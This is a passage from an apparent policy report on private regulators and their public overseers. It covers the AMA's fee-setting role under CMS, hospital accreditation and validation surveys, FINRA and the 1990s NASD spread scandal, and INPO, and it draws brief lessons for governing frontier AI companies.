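By the AMA's count, the cut applies to 91% of physician services. CMS exempted office visits, other services that doctors bill by time, maternity care, services on Medicare's telehealth list and new codes. The AMA estimates that the adjustment lowers overall payment to most specialties by about 1%. Budget neutrality returns the savings to all doctors through a slightly higher conversion factor, so family doctors and psychiatrists, who mostly provide exempt services, are paid more overall.

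Specialists object to the index used to set the 2.5% cut. ASNC's *May 2026 Efficiency Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2026), from a society of heart-imaging specialists, points out that the index reflects productivity across the whole economy. An economy-wide average is a poor guide to how fast doctors read heart scans. CMS also applied the cut to services that the RUC had reviewed within the past year. The AMA says it could not easily reproduce the 2.5% because the government keeps revising the underlying data. It also complains that hospitals have productivity deducted from an annual inflation increase, while doctors get the deduction without the increase.

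In *Stop CMS's Harmful Efficiency Adjustment*, the American College of Surgeons supports H.R. 7520, a bill in Congress that would halt the adjustment unless CMS produced data to justify it. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, has reservations about the adjustment but backs the fee schedule overall in *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Provides Favorable Changes for Primary Care Physicians* (2025).

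The specialists are right that the adjustment is crude, because a procedure that now takes half as long gets the same cut as one that has not changed. If the errors run in both directions, as Chan and his colleagues found for surgery, a uniform cut leaves the ranking of those procedures as wrong as before. The cut does shift money from procedures towards office visits, which was part of the aim. The AMA's defence would be stronger if its surveys had measured the same services well.

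According to the Society of Gynecologic Oncology, CMS has asked for ideas on better evidence, such as the time stamps that hospitals record during operations. For now, it still uses the AMA's surveys. In its announcement of the rule, published by CGS Medicare as *CMS Modernizes Payment Accuracy and Significantly Cuts Spending Waste* (2025), CMS says the adjustment "rebalances the approach" without eliminating the surveys.

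### Congress turns to the codes

While CMS was questioning the valuations, Senator Cassidy, a Republican doctor who chaired the Senate health committee, took up the price of the codes. On 6 October 2025 he wrote to the AMA about its "costly monopoly" (Cassidy, 2025). The AMA replied on 23 October that CPT lets the whole health system communicate and process information efficiently (AMA, 2025). In December Cassidy complained that the AMA had dodged several questions, according to Fierce Healthcare.

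The second letter, from the Senate HELP Committee, listed some of the AMA's 2025 prices: an upfront annual royalty of $1,050, plus $18.50 per user, and a further $18.50 for access to the relative value units, which CMS also publishes. The committee asked how many users had paid, and raised the confidentiality agreement that covers the code-setting process. A society of allergy specialists has since suggested that the AMA broadcast the meetings of the panel and the RUC and disclose more about its licensing, according to ACAAI's *The Senate HELP Committee seeks answers on CPT codes and coverage policies*.

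In May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, linked the codes to possible fraud and waste and asked CMS about coding errors. By August the Trump administration was also examining the AMA's position. STAT (2026) notes that the codes become a target whenever Republicans dislike the AMA's policies, as happened when it supported Obamacare. The complaint about prices could be valid even if the motive is political. But, as with the executive order on medical schools, a private body that depends on government recognition can be pressured over matters unrelated to how well it does its job.

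CMS can also bypass the AMA's codes by creating its own, called G-codes. In its July 2026 proposals, it considered using them to keep the old billing structure for maternity care, which the AMA was replacing, and to pay for remote patient monitoring. New monitoring codes could let CMS make a large cut at once, because the 19% limit on annual cuts to a service's total value applies only to existing codes. The American Society of Hematology, in its *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary*, interpreted the proposals as a sign that CMS might move away from both CPT and the RUC. The AMA warned that keeping the old maternity structure would cause confusion.

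CMS had proposed to halve the payment for the cheaper service when a doctor carries out a procedure and an office visit on the same day. The AMA promised to oppose this vigorously, and the final rule of 4 November 2026 cut the payment by 20% instead.

### Why the agency keeps using the AMA's numbers

CMS has more formal power as an overseer than FERC, because it can set a different value in its own rule. But it usually lacks a better value to substitute. For each disputed service, it would need one backed by evidence strong enough to withstand comments from a specialty society that knows the procedure far better than CMS does.

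CMS has relied largely on the AMA for data on practice expenses, the costs of running a practice. The AMA hired the research firm Mathematica to conduct a new survey of these costs and gave CMS the results in January 2025, but only 6.8% of the practices approached had supplied usable data. CMS declined to use the survey for 2026 because of the low response rate and doubts about whether the sample was representative. It still had only specialty cost data from 2007 or earlier, most of it from a previous AMA survey. In 2026 it proposed to phase out the step that ties payments to those old figures, as part of a move over several years to cost data that it can update and audit.

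CMS acted faster where it already had another source of data. For 2026, it used hospital payment data to set the practice-expense values of several radiation treatments and remote monitoring services. An overseer's legal right to reject a private body's figures is of little use without independent measurements. For AI, that would make the testing capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, as important as its formal powers. The measurements also have to cover the particular thing in dispute. CMS had good economy-wide productivity statistics, but could derive from them only one percentage to apply to thousands of different procedures.

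## Hospital accreditation and the government's checks on it

CMS has little data of its own for checking the AMA's valuations, but it has long collected its own data on hospital safety. Private accreditors inspect most American hospitals for Medicare's purposes, and for decades CMS sent government inspectors to a sample of the same hospitals soon afterwards. Comparing the two sets of findings gives an estimate of how much the private inspectors miss.

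The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that the AMA founded in 1951 with the American Hospital Association (AHA) and three other medical associations. It took over the hospital inspection programme that the American College of Surgeons had run since 1918.

### Deemed status

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it wanted to pay only hospitals that met basic safety standards, but the government had no team of inspectors ready to visit thousands of them. The Joint Commission was already inspecting hospitals, so Congress provided that hospitals accredited by the Commission would count, with minor exceptions, as meeting Medicare's own conditions. This legal treatment is called deemed status.

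A hospital can still choose a government inspection instead, which a state agency carries out for CMS at no charge to the hospital. An accreditor charges a fee, which is higher for larger hospitals, and inspects at least once every three years. Hospitals pay for accreditation partly because many states accept it for their own hospital licences and because accreditors offer advice as well as inspection. State agencies have also been slow to inspect. In 1999 the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that a large and growing number of unaccredited hospitals had gone more than three years without an inspection, according to a later report by the same office.

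For 45 years CMS and its predecessors could not take deemed status away from the Joint Commission's hospitals as a group, because the statute named the Joint Commission. Other accreditors had to apply to the agency. In 2004 members of Congress Pete Stark and Charles Grassley proposed to end this special position. Relias Media's *Bill would increase CMS' authority over JCAHO* quotes Margaret VanAmringe, a Joint Commission vice president, as replying that the organization had "always acted as if the executive branch had the authority".

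Under a law Congress passed in 2008, the Joint Commission has needed CMS's approval since July 2010, as its competitors do. Before approving an accreditor, CMS compares its standards with Medicare's, examines its finances and the training of its inspectors, and takes public comments for 30 days. Approval lasts at most six years. CMS has approved nine accreditors for various kinds of facility. The Joint Commission's competitors in accrediting hospitals include DNV, which CMS approved in 2008.

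CMS can refuse to renew an accreditor's approval, but refusing the Joint Commission would be difficult because thousands of hospitals would need a new inspector. The state agencies that would have to step in have struggled to inspect the hospitals they already oversee.

### How the government rechecks an inspection

Congress authorised government rechecks of accredited hospitals in 1972. CMS calls them validation surveys, and the traditional kind has five steps.

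1. CMS picks a sample of hospitals that an accreditor has recently inspected.
2. A state team inspects each of them against Medicare's conditions, without warning. The team is supposed to do so within 60 days, according to Plunkett, in *2020 Report to Congress*.
3. The team grades each fault. A "condition-level" deficiency is one that substantially limits the hospital's ability to give adequate care or that harms patients' health and safety. Lesser faults are "standard-level".
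4. CMS looks for condition-level deficiencies for which the accreditor cited nothing comparable, and considers whether each fault probably existed when the accreditor visited.
5. If the accreditor missed even one, CMS counts the whole survey as disparate.

The disparity rate is then a simple fraction:

Disparity rate = surveys with at least one missed condition-level deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

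GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) analysed 500 such rechecks. State teams found serious deficiencies at 157 of the 500 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those 157 (78%). The trade report *'Surveyors will be more watchful than ever,' expert says* lists inadequate infection control, weak fire protection and failure to ensure that doctors and nurses were competent among the missed problems.

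The Joint Commission called the findings misleading. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the state teams had found the same hospitals in compliance with 98% of Medicare's requirements. He also pointed out that the inspections predated a new accreditation process. The 98% and the 78% can both be right, because a hospital can meet nearly every requirement and still have one dangerous fault. Since an inspector's job is to find that fault, the 78% is a better measure of the Joint Commission's inspections than the 98%, which is more a measure of the hospitals.

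### The latest disparity rates

The GAO's 78% is a share of the hospitals where state teams found serious problems, while CMS's disparity rate is a share of all the hospitals those teams rechecked. Calculated CMS's way, the 2004 result would be 123 ÷ 500, or about 25%.

The rates for fiscal year 2019, the most recent in CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), were higher than in 2018 for hospitals and lower for some other facilities. The 2018 figures in the table are calculated from the changes CMS reported.

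| Type of facility | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 38% | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 41% | 46% |
| Surgical centres for day patients | 41% | 34% |
| Hospices | 16% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 19% | 8% |

These figures do not prove that hospital accreditors became worse after 2004. A state team that searches harder will raise the disparity rate even if the accreditor's work stays the same, and the accreditor gets no credit for finding faults that the state team misses. State inspections are also imperfect. In 1979 the GAO found that they were less reliable than the Joint Commission's, and that states had recertified hospitals that did not meet essential requirements. CMS could measure how reliable state inspections are by sending two state teams separately to the same hospitals and counting how often they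 disagreed.

However, differences in judgement probably explain only part of the gap. Plunkett reports that many of the missed faults concern buildings and fire safety. Two competent inspectors should usually agree on whether a fire door closes. A rate above 40% is too high for CMS to treat a private inspection as a full substitute for a public one.

CMS has not been able to update the rates properly because it suspended these rechecks during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025), CMS did not announce its report on the 2022 fiscal year until September 2025, and the pandemic affected that period too. For more than six years, hospitals have kept their deemed status without the check meant to justify relying on it.

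### Whether accredited hospitals are better for patients

In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* that compared how patients fared in 4,400 American hospitals, of which accreditors had inspected 3,337 and state agencies the other 1,063. The researchers used Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common operations, and hospitals' scores from a national patient survey.

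| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only two of these differences met the researchers' preset threshold for statistical significance. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, and patients gave state-inspected hospitals slightly better ratings. The small difference in deaths among medical patients did not meet the threshold. The Joint Commission's hospitals did no better than those of other accreditors.

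The study was observational, and hospitals choose who inspects them. Accredited hospitals tend to be large and urban, whereas many state-inspected ones are small and rural, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of such differences. The study also had no group of uninspected hospitals, so it can't show whether inspection saves lives, only that results were similar after private and public inspection. This finding is a reasonable defence of deemed status, since Congress wanted a substitute for public inspection, but it does little to justify the fees for accreditation when hospitals can have a state inspection free.

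### Inspectors who depend on the hospitals they inspect

A hospital chooses its accreditor, so an accreditor that writes a harsh report or withholds approval risks losing the hospital to a more lenient competitor. Ogus saw this danger in letting private regulators compete. Auditors of AI companies would face the same problem if the companies hired them directly. NERC avoids it because utilities cannot choose another reliability body or refuse to pay the levy.

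Four of the nine accreditors also sell advice to facilities they accredit. One common product is the mock survey, a rehearsal of the inspection that ends with a written list of faults. According to CMS, an accreditor might overlook faults at a hospital that has bought its advice, so that the advice appears to have worked, or exaggerate faults at other hospitals to persuade them to buy.

Individual inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. Many are nurses or doctors who also work in hospitals, which keeps their knowledge current. But CMS recently found two inspectors who worked for facilities their own accreditor was accrediting. One had an administrative post at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. Accreditors' directors are often senior managers of accredited hospitals.

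In September 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* raised concerns about accreditors' inspections and consulting, and CMS then began investigating. The agency asked for public comments in December 2018 and received 128. About half of the commenters, mostly accreditors and facilities that used their advice, said consulting created no conflict of interest. The other half, including one accreditor, said it did. CMS proposed new rules in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026. They take effect on 16 June 2027, almost ten years after the article.

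### The 2026 rule and the accreditors' reply

The rule limits when an accreditor may sell advice to a facility it inspects for Medicare. It may not sell advice before the first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint it has received about the facility. With the usual three-year cycle, it can therefore sell advice only in the first two years after each inspection. An accreditor that breaks these limits could lose its approval. An accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees must also stay out of any inspection of a facility in which they or their close relatives have an interest.

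Other provisions make private inspections more like public ones. Accreditors must use the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards, and their inspectors must take CMS's training. Accreditors may no longer give hospitals notice of a visit. Some had given up to an hour's warning or let hospitals rule out certain dates. Accreditors must also withdraw accreditation from a facility that Medicare has expelled. According to a fact sheet from CMS (2026), some expelled facilities had stayed accredited.

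Accreditors that sell advice replied that they already had firewalls, meaning internal rules that stop consultants and inspectors from sharing information. One said that the GAO had reviewed its firewall and found no concerns. CMS answered that a conflict might affect the final decision on accreditation even if the inspectors knew nothing about the consulting. An accreditor also pointed out that the time limits would require its consultants to know when each client's next inspection was due, which its firewall had kept from them. CMS agreed that they would need the dates.

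Some commenters argued that hospitals most need help in the year before an inspection. CMS replied that hospitals could hire an independent consultant or a different accreditor, and that earlier advice leads to more lasting fixes. Other commenters denied that Congress had given CMS any power over accreditors' business practices. CMS relied on its general authority under the Social Security Act to oversee accreditors.

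CMS's case for the limits rests more on incentives than on measured bias. The agency said it had seen no evidence that larger facilities using paid advice consistently did better in inspections than smaller ones without it. The comparison is rough, but it does not support the fear that accreditors treat clients more leniently. The limits still seem sensible, because five accreditors operate without selling advice and hospitals can buy it elsewhere. They do not address the larger conflict of interest, which is that hospitals choose and pay their inspectors.

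CMS also dropped its proposal to make accreditors submit their inspectors' declarations of interest every year and a list of consulting clients every six months. Accreditors must instead provide both when CMS asks and whenever they apply for approval.

Under the rule, state teams will watch the accreditor's inspectors at work instead of inspecting the hospital again afterwards. CMS has been testing this method since 2018. The AHA says it will reduce the burden on hospitals, which will have one visit instead of two. The change also removes the argument about whether a fault appeared between the visits. But inspectors are likely to be more careful when a government team is watching, so the new method may make accreditors look better than they usually are.

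The 2024 proposal would have measured accreditors by an "outcome" disparity rate and a "process" disparity rate. The CMS (2026) memo on the final rule lists only the process rate. An accreditor with a poor score will have to publish a plan to correct its performance, which gives hospitals and patients new information.

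## Stockbroking and nuclear power: a body with legal force and one without it

Advocates of a standards body for AI often cite FINRA and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as models. A stockbroking firm must belong to FINRA to trade for the public, and loses that business if FINRA expels it. It cannot switch to another body, as a hospital can switch accreditors. INPO is a private body that inspects nuclear power stations. The companies that run them may legally leave it, but none ever has.

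### FINRA's income, inspections and sanctions

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It charges firms based on their trading, gross income, registered staff and branches. These charges supplied 60% of its $1.66 billion operating revenue in 2025. The rest came from fees for particular services, such as reviewing advertisements, and from work for other regulators. FINRA's board, which includes both industry and public members, approves the budget and the fees. FINRA must also file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment, as it does other rule changes.

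The charges follow trading volume and firms' revenues, so FINRA's income rises in a boom. In 2025 it took in more than it needed, and the board returned $150 million to member firms. That year FINRA also offered its staff voluntary buyouts, and it planned to spend about 10% less in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025. Its fees were the smallest share of members' revenue in 15 years. A rebate was a normal response to a surplus because FINRA aims to break even, but the board could have spent the money on inspectors instead.

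FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, selecting firms by risk. That is about one per firm every 3.3 years, which is consistent with Cook's statement that FINRA or the SEC examines every firm at least once every four years. FINRA also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint, and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators, or police and prosecutors.

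FINRA can fine firms and individuals, order them to repay customers, suspend them, or permanently bar them from the business. The table draws on the annual report and FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Year | People barred | People suspended | Firms expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 246 | 375 | 2 |
| 2021 | 269 | 386 | 1 |
| 2022 | 227 | 328 | 7 |
| 2023 | 178 | 257 | 5 |
| 2024 | 182 | 354 | 4 |
| 2025 | 187 | 235 | 1 |

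In 2025 FINRA barred about one in 3,400 of the people it oversees. It has used its power to bar people steadily for years, though some brokers now argue in court that the Constitution does not allow a private body to hold it.

### How dealers used their own regulator

FINRA dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. In the 1990s the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and federal law against those dealers.

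A Nasdaq dealer quotes one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. Dealers profit from the gap, called the spread, and investors pay it. Prices at that time generally moved in eighths of a dollar. By custom, dealers whose own spread on a stock was 75 cents or more quoted it only in quarters, which kept the gap between the market's best buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Without the custom, that gap could have fallen to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once at the quoted prices would have lost at least $250, when the loss could have been as little as $125.

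Two-thirds of the 100 most heavily traded Nasdaq stocks had dealer spreads wide enough for the custom of quoting only in quarters to apply. Dealers who offered better prices got complaints by telephone, and some found that other dealers would not trade with them. The SEC concluded that the custom harmed investors, though neither it nor the Justice Department found that all the dealers had met and agreed to fix prices.

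The NASD had known about the custom for years. At a June 1990 meeting, members of its trading committee called it an "ethic" of the market, and the committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive told the NASD's management that dealers were putting pressure on colleagues who narrowed their spreads, and recommended protecting those colleagues. The NASD still did not investigate. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers were avoiding odd eighths, and suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding. The NASD publicly denied it and commissioned research to discredit the finding.

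Dealers had a large say in the NASD's decisions. Committees of members decided whether to prosecute a firm, judged the case and voted on applications to join. In New York, a committee drawn mostly from dealer firms delayed applications from firms likely to use an automatic system for small orders, which dealers disliked because it could force them to trade at their quoted prices. The NASD put substantial effort into prosecuting such firms for breaking the system's rules. In 1994 the same firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honour their quotes, and an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints from consideration.

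The dealers policed one another with some success, but the custom they enforced cost their customers money. Peer pressure therefore protects the public only when the members' shared interest matches the public's.

The SEC accepted some responsibility because it was supposed to supervise the NASD. It opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, more than four years after the committee meeting, and only after academics, journalists and investors' lawyers had drawn attention to the problem.

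The SEC censured the NASD and ordered reforms. Outsiders gained a majority on the main board, and the NASD put regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. Dealers' committees lost the power to decide whom to prosecute, and professional hearing officers began presiding over disciplinary cases, although industry members kept a majority on each panel. According to the SEC (1996), the NASD also had to ban improper coordination between dealers and build a system for tracing trades. Instead of paying a financial penalty, it promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and surveillance.

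### Whether the sanctions deter

The SEC's inquiry also produced some of the better evidence on deterrence. Dealers had to report each trade within 90 seconds so that investors could see current prices. Between February and December 1994, they reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. That year the NASD brought only three cases for bad reporting against firms that also belonged to the exchange, a group that included the largest firms. In 1995, after learning of the SEC's concerns, it brought 16, and its cases over dishonoured quotes rose from two to 13. Late reporting fell that year, although the NASD was also improving its surveillance, which may explain part of the fall. The timing fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that a private regulator works harder when a public agency is watching.

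It is harder to tell how well FINRA deters misconduct now. It publishes counts of punishments, which can fall either because firms behave better or because FINRA looks for misconduct less diligently. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024, while fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose 77% to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* mentions several possible reasons for the fall in cases, including a strong stock market, fewer firms and a preference for fixing problems over punishing them. Another analysis, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), describes "a significant reining-in of FINRA's enforcement program".

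FINRA's fines are small compared with the industry's profits. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. Its members earned $115 billion before tax that year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, so the fines were about six cents for every $100 of pre-tax profit. FINRA may spend fine money only on specific purposes such as investor education, which reduces the temptation to fine firms to pay its running costs.

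Expulsion and a lifetime bar are much more serious threats, but mainly to individuals and smaller firms. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* report that it fined UBS Financial Services $20 million over its controls against money laundering, and that it expelled the brokerage Reid & Rudiger and barred its co-founders. Expelling a firm as large as UBS would disrupt many customers, so FINRA would hesitate to do it. Executives of small firms have long complained that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back.

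Many brokers with a history of misconduct also stay in business. In a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit more. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those dismissed found work at another firm in the industry within a year. These figures suggest that FINRA's sanctions and employers' discipline fail to deter much misconduct. This study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. INPO keeps its assessments of nuclear plants secret, so nobody outside the industry can do a similar study of its work.

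### INPO's inspections and private grades

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". The industry founded INPO that December. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept all its powers and continued its own inspections.

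INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its 22 members include every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. They pay most of its budget of about $110 million through dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. INPO has about 375 staff, including engineers on loan from the companies. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, so it is even less independent than the dealer-dominated board that the SEC made the NASD change. A council of outsiders advises the board but cannot overrule it.

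The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It examined the equipment, watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at how managers dealt with known problems.

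INPO has since changed this routine and now alternates full reviews by 18 to 25 people with smaller visits. The basic team for a smaller visit is four people, but the size depends on the plant's record. This saves effort at well-run plants, but it relies on INPO being able to tell from data which plants are well run.

INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference, according to the National Commission, INPO's president met the companies' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot to peers who understood exactly what it meant. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, although INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. Chief executives would have resented having their grades published.

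If a company ignores INPO's concerns, INPO's chief executive can take them to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and finally can suspend the company's membership. Suspension would be expensive because of its effect on insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the nuclear companies own together, covers damage to members' plants and losses from long shutdowns. It charges lower premiums to plants with top grades and requires a company that leaves INPO to show that it has equally good oversight from elsewhere. The National Commission expected that in practice the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling the company's cover.

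INPO argues that secrecy makes plant workers more willing to admit mistakes. This is plausible, since fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would discourage workers from doing so. Secrecy also means the public has to trust grades it cannot see. The NRC receives some of INPO's data and may watch some inspections if the company agrees. When INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it makes sure someone reports the violation to the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

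### Why each operator had a reason to police the others

In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees wrote that each company behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. After the accident, the companies saw that another one anywhere in the country could turn the public against every nuclear plant and lead the NRC to demand costly changes at all of them. The companies had billions of dollars in reactors that they could not move or use for anything else. Most also had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they lost little by showing one another how to run a plant better.

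Nuclear companies had a stronger reason than Nasdaq's dealers to catch careless members. A nuclear company that neglected maintenance saved money but exposed every other company to the consequences of an accident, whereas when a dealer overcharged investors, competitors who followed the same custom profited too.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, attributes INPO's creation mainly to liability law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant. Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring each other. But in 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor for each accident, little compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Fear of closure and stricter regulation probably mattered more. The maximum has since risen above $150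 million per reactor, so the liability argument is stronger now than when the companies founded INPO.

Although members faced a common danger, some challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Senior executives then reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority. James Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, names the involvement of chief executives as one of five reasons for its success, along with a focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. A plant manager will find it harder to keep disputing an inspector's findings once the company's chief executive has had to explain them to 20 other chief executives.

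### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors, met company officials and wrote increasingly blunt letters, but it could not get the company to fix the problems. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

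Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's permission to restart. It submitted a recovery plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The National Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order and that the case established INPO's reputation for "clout".

The case suggests that INPO's own power was limited. INPO understood the plant's problems early and knew enough about management to recognise a poor recovery plan, but the company could resist its peers as long as the plant was running and earning money. After the shutdown order, delay became expensive, and INPO's opinion affected when the company could start earning again.

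Both inspectors failed at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, which was roughly 15 centimetres thick. At the bottom of the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held in the very high-pressure cooling water. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, whose overgrown trees helped cause the blackout of 2003.

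The acid had been leaking at Davis-Besse for years. The NRC had inspectors based permanently at the plant, and INPO's teams visited regularly, but neither discovered the damage. The NRC thought the plant was well run. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let it run until February 2002. INPO gave no plant, including Davis-Besse, its lowest grade between the late 1980s and 2011.

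A second inspectorate may therefore miss the same fault as the first if both trust the company's records and think well of its managers. INPO runs the same risk when it makes lighter visits to plants with good records, although it now also monitors performance data continuously.

In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactors of the same type as Davis-Besse's, and in 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. These steps could help other plants avoid the same fault, but INPO had no legal power to keep Davis-Besse closed. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years and later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

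### Whether INPO could have worked alone

American nuclear plants have become more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant now produces more than 93% of its possible output, with radiation doses to workers near their lowest ever. Emergency reactor shutdowns reached record lows before rising again in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners in competitive electricity markets had a strong financial reason to keep their plants running. Every plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

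Rees admired INPO but concluded that it depended on the NRC's backing. The National Commission agreed, calling self-policing an important supplement to government oversight but "not a substitute" for it. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any similar body for offshore oil would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

In defending INPO, Devanney cites its experienced inspectors, who knew where plants usually go wrong, and insurance, which makes membership almost unavoidable without any law. The inspectors' skill is a real advantage, since INPO can match industry salaries and borrow staff from its members. The insurance argument is weaker because the companies own the insurer. If most of them wanted gentler inspections, they could relax both the insurer's conditions and INPO's standards, whereas the NRC can close a plant without their agreement.

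In finance, a common danger did not lead companies to police each other. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary scheme that largely left the biggest investment banks to assess their own risks. Each bank stood to lose if another collapsed, but they created nothing like INPO. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and others badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the scheme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

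Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, take a more favourable view of voluntary schemes. Their Oxford study draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argues that industry groups have the expertise and resources to do important safety work. Both industries also have a public regulator that can ground an aircraft or close a plant, so the two cases are good evidence for combining private and public oversight, but they cannot show that private oversight would work alone. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators.

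The oil industry has tried to copy part of the model. The National Commission noted that oil companies were more varied than nuclear operators and more worried about revealing their technology to competitors. It also warned the industry not to put a safety body inside the American Petroleum Institute, a lobbying group that had long opposed stricter rules, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety there.

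INPO now has to win over new companies that did not live through Three Mile Island. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that many of these companies take part in INPO's supplier programme, but that it had had little contact with some others, many of which are developing very small reactors. No law requires those developers to join INPO, though they will need an NRC licence to run a commercial reactor.

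## Antitrust and constitutional limits on private rule-makers

American law limits an industry's rule-making body in two ways, depending on where the body gets its authority. If companies set it up by agreement, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do, antitrust law treats its rules as agreements between competitors. If Congress gives it power over companies that never agreed to join, the Constitution limits how much of that power a private body may hold. Supervision by a public agency helps with both problems, though courts disagree about how much supervision is enough.

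### What the AMA was not allowed to do

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A competitor or customer that wins a Sherman Act case can recover three times its losses.

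The AMA lost two major antitrust cases over its code of ethics. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought the first in 1975. The code discouraged doctors from advertising, accepting pay that the profession considered inadequate, and forming partnerships with non-doctors. In 1979 the FTC found that these rules restricted price competition and obstructed health plans that employed salaried doctors. It ordered the AMA to stop, but let it keep rules against false or deceptive advertising. An appeals court largely upheld the order in 1980 and rejected the AMA's argument that the FTC had no authority over a non-profit. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1982, which left the order in force without setting a national precedent.

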